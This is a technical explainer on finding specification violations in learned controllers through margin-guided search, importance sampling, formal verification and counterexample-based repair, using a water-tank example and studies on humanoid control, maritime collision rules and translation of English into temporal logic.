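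Each task also needs its own score. Falsification usually uses the robustness margin, the signed distance between a run and the boundary of the rule. For finding the most likely failure, Corso and colleagues describe a score that equals the margin if the run complies and −p(x) if it doesn't, where p(x) is the run's probability. Any violation therefore scores lower than any compliant run, and the most probable violation scores lowest, so a program can search for it by minimising the score. For Lean, one surge scores −0.0188 and two surges score −0.0004.

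They also describe a simpler score, the margin minus λp(x), which may be easier to minimise but depends on the weight λ. Lean has a margin of 0 without a surge and −10 with one. If λ is above about 11, the ordinary run without surges scores lower than every failure because it is much more probable. To estimate the failure probability, the tester scores each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores.

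### Following the margin downhill

Suppose a controller repeats run A's inflows of 40, 0, 30 and 0 litres regardless of the level, and demand in each step can be anything from 20 to 30 litres. A tester searches for a sequence of four demands that makes the controller break the rule.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out a common search method based on simulated annealing, a general technique for minimising a function:

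1. Choose a permitted input at random, run the controller and calculate the margin.
2. If the margin is negative, stop and report the input.
3. Otherwise, change the input slightly and run the controller again.
4. If the margin has fallen, continue from the new input. If it has risen by Δ, continue from the new input only with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
5. Lower T and repeat, starting again from a new random input after a set number of changes, until the program finds a violation or the budget runs out.

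A short invented search on the tank might go like this:

| Trial | Demand in steps 1–4 | Level at the start and after each step | Margin | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 20, 25, 20 | 50, 65, 45, 50, 30 | 20 | starts here |
| 2 | 25, 28, 25, 20 | 50, 65, 37, 42, 22 | 12 | continues from trial 2 |
| 3 | 25, 28, 22, 20 | 50, 65, 37, 45, 25 | 15 | returns to trial 2 |
| 4 | 25, 28, 25, 30 | 50, 65, 37, 42, 12 | 2 | continues from trial 4 |
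| 5 | 30, 28, 25, 30 | 50, 60, 32, 37, 7 | −3 | reports a violation |

In trial 3 the margin rose by 3. At a temperature of 5, the program still had a 55 per cent chance of continuing from that input. Because it sometimes accepts a worse input, the program can leave a region that contains no violation but where every small change raises the margin.

Random testing would also find a violation here, since one sequence in 24 would break the rule if all demands in the range were equally likely. The margin is more useful when violations are rarer, because it distinguishes a run that nearly failed from one that never came close.

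The margin can also fail to guide the search. If demand is 20 litres in every step, the margin of 20 comes from the level of 70 after step one. Raising the last demand to 25 brings the tank closer to running low, but the margin stays at 20. Corso and colleagues mention a 2019 method for rules that mix quantities in different units. It calculates a separate margin for each quantity and learns during the search which one to minimise.

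Minimising the return instead would not work on this controller, because it always buys 70 litres at the low price and so has a return of −70 in all five trials, including the violation. Where returns do vary, a run that violates the specification can have a higher return than a safe one. Among the tank's four original runs, a search for the lowest return would pick run C, which is safe, and rank run B, which empties the tank, last.

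### How many random tests are enough?

The simplest alternative to a guided search is to draw conditions at random and count failures. If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below ε, a tester needs about 3/ε tests without a failure, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives a looser limit of at least 1/ε tests. A controller whose failure rate is ε still has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1/ε tests and a 14 per cent chance of passing 2/ε, although the paper's appendix mistakenly puts the second figure above 50 per cent.

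Their example is a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company has to show that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. This would take at least 100 million miles of test driving, and about 300 million miles without a crash for 95 per cent confidence. The company could have to repeat the test every time it changes the car's software.

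### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2018 that this limit already mattered for ordinary research controllers. They tested two kinds in simulation. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid standing and failed if the head dropped below a fixed height. In both cases, failure was a yes-or-no event defined separately from the return.

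Unlike the tank's reward, the rewards for both these controllers included a large penalty for failing, and the researchers had taken extra steps to make the controllers reliable. A typical humanoid controller, trained for about 300,000 episodes, still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

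Uesato and colleagues guided their search with a neural network rather than the margin. They trained it to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, meaning the humanoid's first pose or the shape of the track. The finished controller failed too rarely to supply examples, so they used records from earlier in training, when it failed more often. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the controller's actions, so it could distinguish a difficult start from a weak controller.

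To search for a failure, the program drew 10,000 starting poses at random, or 1,000 tracks, and ran the controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this until the controller failed. These are the median results for five controllers of each kind:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
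| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one humanoid controller, because that controller had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed from others.

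The method depends on the finished controller failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption, but two simulated tasks can't show how often it holds. They didn't compare the predictor with a search guided by the margin, which would have been easy to define for the humanoid as the lowest head height in the run minus the permitted minimum.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

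Finding a failure quickly doesn't show how often failures occur, because the tester has chosen unusually dangerous starting states. Importance sampling corrects for this choice. If a starting state x has probability p(x) in normal use and the tester picks it with probability q(x), each failure from x is weighted by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a tank starts nearly empty in one run out of 1,000, and all failures come from such starts. If a tester starts 50 of 100 tests with a nearly empty tank, each of those 50 tests gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 10 of them fail, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002/100, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, random testing would take 5,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

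The estimate is correct on average for any q that includes every start from which failure is possible, but a poor choice of q makes it vary widely. If f(x) is the probability of failure from start x, the variance depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starts. Uesato and colleagues prove that this sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If two starts are equally common in normal use but one fails four times as often, this q picks the riskier start twice as often. Because f is unknown, they used the predictor in its place.

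Random testing needed 510,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three in 95 per cent of attempts, while the new method needed 15,000. For driving, random testing needed 11,000 episodes and the new method 750. However, if the predictor rates a dangerous start as safe, the new method rarely tests it, and a small sample will often underestimate the failure rate.

The researchers also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid controller saved during training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because none of the 36 failed during the test. The predictor-based method chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. Later versions were not always safer, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

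### Searching with a cheaper copy of the controller

Later work has also made each test faster. Shi and colleagues found that when an established tool, PSY-TaLiRo, searched for violations in a small simulated car, running the neural-network controller took 79 per cent of the time.

Their method, Synthify, replaces the controller during the search with a proxy, a short program that imitates it. For the car, the proxy is a single line that calculates the steering signal from the heading angle η and the distance d from the centre of the road:

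steering = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

Synthify uses simulated annealing on this proxy to minimise the margin. Whenever it finds a violation, it repeats the run with the real controller. If the real controller also violates the rule, Synthify reports the run. If not, it adjusts the proxy to imitate the controller more closely from that starting point and continues searching.

Synthify also splits a rule joined by "and" into its parts. The car's rule, for example, sets left and right limits on both angle and distance, so it has four parts. A search on the whole rule tends to keep finding violations of the part that is easiest to break. Synthify therefore usually picks a part at random, and otherwise picks the one with the lowest margin so far.

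Shi and colleagues compared the two tools on eight control systems, with 50 searches each and ten repetitions:

| | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found a violation | 54.5% | 100% |
| Parts of the rules violated at least once | 35.3% | 83.9% |
| Time to find one violation (five systems) | 33.2 s | 2.6 s |

The averages combine very different results across systems. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in at least 96 per cent of searches on four systems and in none on three others. Much of the gain in speed comes from one system, a platoon of four cars, where the time fell from 129 seconds to 1 second. On the other four timed systems, Synthify was about two to five times as fast. When the researchers removed the proxy but still split the rules, the success rate fell to 51.7 per cent, so the proxy seems to account for most of the improvement in finding violations.

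The eight systems came from a set of 15. The researchers left out the other seven because earlier experiments had found no violations in them. The comparison therefore shows how quickly the tools find violations that exist, but not how much an engineer should trust a controller when Synthify finds none.

### What a counterexample proves, and what a failed search leaves open

A violating run shows that the controller doesn't always meet its specification in the simulator under the written assumptions. Anyone with the same simulator can repeat the run to check. The run doesn't show that the physical machine would fail, because the simulator may be wrong. It also doesn't show that another controller would have avoided the violation, or that violations exceed a permitted rate.

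Small numerical errors can also create or hide a violation near the limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that the organisers of this yearly contest for verification programs now address this by recalculating every reported counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the rule only after they allow an error of 0.0001, the program that reported it keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result to declare another program's proof wrong.

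A search that finds no counterexample is much harder to interpret. Corso and colleagues write that testers regard a system as safe if they find no failure after "adequate exploration", or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. It is difficult to show that the exploration was adequate.

After 1,000 random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided the tests follow the same probabilities as real use. The tester can't say this after 1,000 trials of a margin-guided search that also finds no failure, because each trial depended on earlier ones and all of them may have fallen in a harmless region. An engineer might reasonably find the search result more reassuring if the method usually finds violations in similar systems, but that is a judgement about the method, not a calculated probability.

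A tester can sometimes show from a few runs that all the others comply. With demand at 20 litres per step, the controller that repeats run A's inflows has a margin of 20 litres. If each demand differs from 20 litres by less than 5, the level stays less than 20 litres from its simulated value throughout the four steps, so this one simulation shows that infinitely many runs comply. The argument is this simple only because the controller ignores the level. A learned controller could respond to a small change in the level with a large change in the inflow, and the tester would have to bound that too.

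### Proofs about a network and proofs about the whole system

Formal verification extends this idea by calculating with whole sets of states at once. Suppose the tank starts at 50 litres with run A's inflows, and demand at each step can be anything from 20 to 27 litres. The level must then be between 63 and 70 litres after step one, 36 and 50 after step two, 39 and 60 after step three, and 12 and 40 after step four. All these ranges are within the limits of 10 and 90, so no permitted sequence of demands can break the rule. If demand can reach 30 litres, the last range becomes 0 to 40 and the proof fails, which is consistent with the violation the search found at that demand.

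This proof covers the closed loop, in which the controller's action changes the tank's level and the new level affects the next step. Many proofs about neural networks cover only a single output, including those by Katz and colleagues for the aircraft networks. A similar rule for the tank might be that the controller adds no water when the level is above 75. A controller that never pumps would satisfy this rule, but the tank would still run empty.

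Programs for checking single outputs have become powerful. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits. It found counterexamples for 1,182 and proved that the rule held for the other 1,982. The problems included 186 about the aircraft networks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The original checks of those networks had taken from seconds to days, and some had never finished.

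The results also illustrate how much easier it is to find a violation than to rule one out. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, first uses the network's gradients to search for a counterexample, then tries one quick method of proof. It entered fewer groups of problems than the winner, but found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) and only 27 per cent as many proofs (544).

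Recalculating the output easily exposes a wrong counterexample, but a wrong claim of proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a violation. The competition therefore includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Requiring programs to produce proofs that others can check is still a long-term goal. Checking matters more as verification programs become quicker to write. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second, solving 3,108 problems. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, but they recorded at least one incorrect or incomplete answer for eight of the 13 programs, including one for the winner.

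Only a small part of the competition concerns closed loops. One group of 12 problems combines a controller, a model of the system and a "safety certificate" into a single network. The certificate defines a region of states, and the program has to prove that the region contains no unsafe state and that the system can't leave it in one step. If both hold, a system that starts in the region stays safe forever. A check of single outputs can therefore establish closed-loop safety, but someone first has to find a suitable certificate, and these systems have only two to six state variables. In another group, about the stability of a small flying robot's controller, a neural network approximates the robot's equations of motion, so a proof applies to the robot only as far as the approximation is accurate.

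### Using counterexamples to repair a controller

Once a tester has found a violation, the controller can then be trained on the situation that caused it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this with counterexamples from closed-loop verification. Its controllers are decision trees, which select an action through a series of tests, such as whether the level is below 55.

The verifier starts with the set of all permitted starting states and splits it wherever the tree would choose different actions. It then calculates where each piece could be one step later, and repeats this for up to 200 steps. When a set's exact shape is too complicated, the verifier replaces it with a larger, simpler set that contains it. A verdict of "safe" is therefore a proof, but the verifier may also report "unsafe" when the controller is safe.

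When some piece breaks the rule, the program traces it back to an earlier set of states that led to the violation. Training from the violation would be useless because the controller could no longer prevent it. The program then continues training, starting half the episodes from the traced-back states and half from ordinary ones, and verifies the new controller. It keeps the new version only if its verification result is at least as good as before or, in one of the two tasks, strictly better.

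The first task was to balance a pole on a cart for 200 steps. The reward counted every step before a failure, so it fully covered the safety rule. Even so, König and colleagues found that none of six controllers with nearly perfect average returns passed verification for all 200 steps. They sampled 100 million starting states for one controller and found 12 that led to a violation within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 random episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

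To measure what the counterexamples contributed, the researchers ran the same cycle of training and verification with ordinary starting states only. These are the averages for the final controllers:

| | Before repair | With counterexamples | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Pole: return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
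| Car: runs that ended with a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Car: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Pole controllers trained with counterexamples reached an average of 85 proved steps after two rounds of training, while those trained with ordinary starts needed ten rounds. But no controller had a proof for all 200 steps, and about three-quarters of the measured gain also occurred without counterexamples. That comparison may understate the value of counterexamples, because the verifier stopped counting proved steps when it ran out of memory, which happened in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without.

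On the pole task, repair lowered the average return by 15 per cent. The median was still 492, so a minority of controllers accounted for most of the loss. König and colleagues suggest that the loss occurred because the extra training covered only the first 200 steps, while the return counted up to 500. A controller could therefore become safer early on but let the pole fall more often later.

In the second task, a car had to build up speed in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Return rose, but "safe" meant reaching the top within 200 steps, which the reward also encouraged, so there was little reason to expect repair to hurt performance. A harder test would be a system like the water tank, where the behaviour with the highest return breaks the rule, so even a perfect repair must lower return.

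## When is the specification itself at fault?

König and colleagues retrained their controllers on the violations their verifier found. But if the rule itself contains a mistake, retraining makes the controller follow the mistake more closely, and the engineer should change the rule instead.

### Rules that are too strict or too weak

Run D breaks the tank's rule with a single high reading, although nothing spills. If the company chose the limit of 90 only to prevent spills, the rule is too strict. A better rule would require the level to stay below the tank's capacity of 120 litres, and to return to 90 or below within one step whenever it exceeds 90:

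□[0,4]((level ≥ 10) ∧ (level < 120) ∧ ((level > 90) → ◇[0,1](level ≤ 90)))

Under this rule, run D's margin rises from −10 to 10. The run with levels of 50, 80, 100, 100 and 100 also had a margin of −10 under the old rule, and its margin doesn't change because its level stays too high. But if the company chose 90 to leave room for rainwater, the old rule was right and run D was dangerous. The formula doesn't include the reason for the limit, so the engineer has to ask someone who knows it.

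The range rule is also too weak, because it ignores water quality. Suppose consumers draw only 1 litre a day and the controller replaces it. At a constant level of 90 litres, water spends 90 days in the tank on average, compared with 10 days at 10 litres. Both levels comply, although the water in the fuller tank may be stale. A search for counterexamples can't reveal this error, because the runs with stale water satisfy the rule. To find it, someone has to check whether the runs that passed were acceptable.

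### Rules that never apply, and rules that conflict

The tank's timed rule applies only when the level exceeds 75 litres. The level never exceeds 75 in runs A, B and C, so they satisfy the rule vacuously. Run B passes even though it empties the tank. Only run D triggers the rule, and it fails. The compliance rate is therefore 75 per cent over all four runs, but zero among runs that trigger the rule. If a typing error changed 75 to 750, no run could trigger the rule and every controller would pass.

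Two reasonable rules can also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the fire service wants at least 70 litres in the tank after every step, and a noise rule forbids pumping in steps two and four. The pump can raise the level to at most 80 litres by the end of step one, and without pumping in step two it falls to 60 or less. A controller can satisfy either rule alone, but every run breaks at least one. More training can't fix this, so someone has to relax a rule or decide which has priority.

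### Faulty gauges and faulty simulators

On a real tank, a monitor can check only the gauge. If the gauge reads 15 litres too high, it shows 15 when the tank is empty, so the run satisfies a rule written as □(gauge ≥ 10). If a loose wire makes the gauge drop to 0, the monitor reports a violation even with 50 litres in the tank. The engineer should state the rule over the true level and then derive a stricter limit for the gauge. If the gauge is never wrong by more than 5 litres, a reading between 15 and 85 guarantees a level between 10 and 90.

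Sometimes the rule and the controller are sound but the simulator is wrong. Suppose a programming error halves the simulated pump's output. With run A's inflows, the simulated levels are 50, 50, 30, 25 and 5, so the tester reports a violation, although the real tank would finish at 40. Conversely, if the real pump has worn down to half its output and the simulator still models a new one, the simulated run passes even though the real tank would break the rule.

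Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) study the second kind of error in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*. In one example, a simulated car has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. The trained controller obeys these limits under the standard settings, but crosses a boundary when the researchers change how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. They look for the smallest change that leads to a violation, because they consider small deviations more likely in practice. An outer search varies the settings, and an inner search looks for a violating run under each one. For the tank with run A's inflows, the smallest loss of pump output that leads to a violation is about 43 per cent, because the controller orders 70 litres and the tank needs 40 of them to finish at 10.

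### Sorting a reported violation

An engineer can check a reported violation against these causes in order:

1. Repeat the run and recompute the margin. If the margin is smaller than the simulator's numerical error, or the verdict depends on a time window that runs past the end of the run, the result is inconclusive.
2. Check that the written assumptions allow the disturbances, and compare the simulated behaviour with measurements from the real system. If they disagree, correct the simulator.
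3. Compare the signal in the rule with the quantity that matters. If the rule uses a faulty reading, restate it.
4. Describe the run to someone who knows the system but hasn't seen the verdict. If that person finds the run acceptable and can explain why, the rule is probably too strict.
5. Look for any controller that would comply under the same conditions. If a controller can satisfy each rule alone but not all of them together, the rules conflict. If no controller can satisfy one of the rules even alone, the violation is unavoidable, and the design or the assumptions have to change.
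6. If none of these explains the violation, repair the controller.

For run D, the answer at step 4 depends on the reason for the 90-litre limit. Run B reaches step 6 because customers had no water and run A complied under the same conditions.

Weak and vacuous rules need a separate check because they miss real violations instead of reporting false ones. The engineer can count how often each rule's trigger occurred and write a few bad runs, such as a month of stale water, to confirm that the rule rejects them.

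### From collision regulations to formulas

Several of these problems arise with the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs). They describe crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters between motor vessels. A "stand-on" vessel must keep its course and speed. A "give-way" vessel must change course clearly enough for others to notice, and human crews decide what is clear enough.

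In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, wrote the rules for two motor vessels in temporal logic and checked them against real traffic data for over 1,200 vessels. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, revised the formulas and added an emergency rule. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, then rewrote the three give-way rules in signal temporal logic. With times in seconds, each has the form

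□(lasting encounter → (◇[60,135] turned by 20° ∧ ◇[60,210] ¬collision course)).

The researchers had to replace judgement with numbers based on knowledge of navigation. An encounter counts once it has lasted 60 seconds. Two vessels are on a collision course if circles with a radius of 900 metres around them would overlap within seven minutes at their current courses and speeds. Because the thresholds are fixed, a turn of 19 degrees is a violation even if the other crew would have noticed it.

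The translators also had to settle questions that the regulations leave open, such as which way to turn when overtaking. Krasowski and Althoff's controller chooses a side based on the other vessel's heading, while the formula that Müller and colleagues use accepts a turn to either side.

Other parts of the regulations are missing from the formulas. With three vessels, one vessel may have to keep its course for the second and change it for the third, and the regulations don't resolve the conflict. Both studies therefore allow only two vessels. In an emergency, a vessel must minimise the risk of collision, but Krasowski and Althoff found no definition of this precise enough to formalise, so they designed emergency manoeuvres that they couldn't verify against the regulations. Müller and colleagues leave out emergencies and the tested vessel's duties when it is the stand-on vessel. Krasowski,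 Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) report that there is no standard for simulating vessels that react to each other, so the simulator involves choices too.

### Training a vessel on counterexamples

Müller and colleagues used the formulas to find difficult encounters during training. In each round, the program drew 16 starting situations and searched for steering and speed commands for the other vessel that would make the current controller break a rule, trying up to 320 sets of commands per situation. The results replaced the oldest encounters in a pool of 1,024, and the controller trained on random draws from that pool. The other vessel had to obey its own rules so it couldn't force a violation by steering illegally.

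A search on the ordinary margin can work poorly for a rule that has a trigger, because that margin doesn't separate how close a run came to triggering the rule from how well the vessel responded. The researchers calculated the two separately and searched first for an encounter, and only then for a failed response. They also converted all distances, angles and speeds into seconds by dividing each by the fastest rate at which a vessel could change it. For example, a vessel that doesn't turn at all is 20 degrees short of the required turn, or about 23 seconds at the maximum turning rate.

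For comparison, the researchers trained a baseline controller on random encounters. Both kinds of controller used PPO and the same reward, which included a penalty for breaking the rules. They tuned the training settings for the baseline and reused them for the others. They trained ten controllers with each of three search methods, which gave similar results. The table gives average percentages over 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 difficult ones from the training pools.

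| | Random: baseline | Random: with falsification | Difficult: baseline | Difficult: with falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs that complied | 95.7 | 96.3–96.6 | 57.6 | 86.7–86.8 |
| Runs that triggered a rule | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 | 66.1 | 47.1–49.8 |
| Compliance among triggered runs | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |

In random encounters, falsification roughly halved the violation rate among runs that triggered a rule, from 22 to 10–11 per cent. Over all runs, violations fell only from 4.3 to about 3.5 per cent, because the new controllers triggered the rules more often. The paper treats more frequent encounters as an advantage for training, but a vessel that safely avoids an encounter also complies with the rules.

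The new controllers' gain over the baseline is larger in difficult encounters, but the test is less independent. These encounters came from the pools on which the new controllers had trained, whereas the baseline had not trained on encounters of this kind.

However, in random encounters the new controllers reached their destination in only 44 to 47 per cent of runs, compared with 75 per cent for the baseline. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between compliance and progress, and in their plotted examples the new controller made wider evasive turns. None of the formulas requires a vessel to arrive, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that a controller is useful.

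About one in ten triggered runs still broke a rule. Krasowski and Althoff's 2024 controller had no such violations in its tests, because it could choose only actions that a program had checked against the formulas. Such a safeguard enforces the formulas exactly, including any mistakes in them.

### Translating English into formulas

Most engineers state requirements in ordinary language, and translating them into formulas by hand is slow and prone to error. In *RESTL* (2026), Fang, Jin and colleagues presented a program that translates English into signal temporal logic. They trained a language model, LLaMA 3-8B, on pairs of sentences and formulas, then improved it by reinforcement learning with four rewards. Three compare the formula's conditions, text and length with those of a reference formula, and the fourth compares the original sentence with a translation of the formula back into English.

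The two datasets each contain 14,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. "Formula accuracy" measures how exactly the symbols match the reference.

| Formula accuracy (%) | STL-DivEn collection | DeepSTL collection |
|---|---|---|
| RESTL | 68.4 | 59.9 |
| KGST, the best earlier method | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA 3-8B without the four rewards | 49.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4 (early 2024 version) | 47.3 | 22.6 |

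These figures don't measure how many formulas have the right meaning, because a correct formula loses points if it is written in a different form, and one with a single wrong symbol may lose few. In 100 of RESTL's formulas, the researchers counted 6 errors in the conditions, 15 in the operators and 18 in the numbers, and 14 redundant parts.

A single wrong symbol can make a rule too weak. In one of the paper's examples, the model without the four rewards translated "remains" as "eventually" instead of "always". Suppose a tank rule requires that whenever the level exceeds 75, it remains below 90 for the next two readings. In run D, the level reaches 80 after step one, which triggers the rule, and the next two readings are 70 and 100. The run breaks the correct rule because 100 is above 90, but it satisfies the mistranslated rule because 70 is below 90.

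A missing condition can make a rule too strict. Another requirement was that a car in reverse gear should brake if its rear radar detects an obstacle. The model left out the reverse-gear condition, so the formula would also require a car driving forwards to brake whenever its rear radar detected an obstacle.

The tests compare formulas with reference formulas, so they don't establish whether the original sentence said what its author wanted, or whether the formula gives the right verdict on a controller's runs. An engineer can check the verdicts by applying the formula to a few runs whose correct verdicts are known. Checking run D this way would have exposed the error with "remains".

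### Inferring a constraint from preferences

Some requirements are hard to put into words at all. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, instead learn a cost from judgements about runs. For each pair of runs, a judge indicates which is safer and whether each is acceptable. A neural network learns a cost Ĉ for each run that fits these answers, with zero as the limit. In the standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that the judge prefers run 1 to run 2 is

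σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The controller then maximises its reward while keeping the expected learned cost at or below zero.

Comparisons determine the order of the costs better than their size. Suppose the true limit is an average cost of 10, and a controller has a cost of 5 in nine runs and 100 in the tenth. Its average of 14.5 exceeds the limit. A network could assign −5 to each of the nine runs and 20 to the tenth. It would rank every pair and classify every run correctly, but the average would be −2.5, so the controller would appear to comply.

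Li and colleagues reduce this error by training the network to give unacceptable runs a cost above some positive number δ, not just above zero, which raises the estimated cost of those runs. During the controller's training, the program adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unacceptable runs matches the share in new labels. Matching the shares can't guarantee the right average. In the example above, the predicted and true shares are both one in ten, yet the average is wrong.

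The researchers gave each method 20,000 queries per task and tested it on six tasks with simulated robots. These are the true average costs on the three navigation tasks:

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | New method | Standard preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

The new method's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks, while the standard model's was within it on only one. On Goal and Button, the new method earned almost as much reward as a controller trained on the true cost, but on Push it earned a third less.

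A program, not a person, judged these robots, generating its answers from the true cost. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a rule that already exists in numerical form, but not that people's judgements contain one consistent rule. On the Goal task, wrong answers in 10 per cent of cases more than doubled the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, and when 30 per cent were wrong, the new method was slightly less accurate than the standard one. A smaller experiment with a language model did use human judgements, but another language model judged the results.

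### Does a formal rule only move the problem?

A designer who can't choose the right penalty may be no better at choosing the right formula. The maritime work partly supports this. The researchers had to decide for themselves how far a vessel should turn and what it means to minimise risk, because formal logic didn't settle either question. Learning from preferences moves such decisions to the people who label the runs.

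People can inspect, test and revise an explicit rule without changing the controller. A ship's captain can read "20 degrees within 135 seconds" and disagree with it. Krasowski and Althoff could test their formulas on recorded traffic before anyone trained a controller on them. In the tank example, an engineer can revise the upper limit and recheck all the stored runs at once, but must retrain the controller to see the effect of a new penalty.

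This is a good reply for rules that people can read, including machine translations. It is weaker for a learned cost, because people can test a neural network on examples but can't read its rule. It also doesn't help with requirements that nobody has thought of, since someone reading a formula about water levels may not notice that water quality is missing.

Being able to revise a rule also makes it tempting to loosen it until the controller passes. One safeguard is to agree beforehand on the verdicts for a set of runs, then recheck all of them after every change. The new upper limit for the tank passes this test if it accepts run D and still rejects run B and the run that stays at 100 litres.
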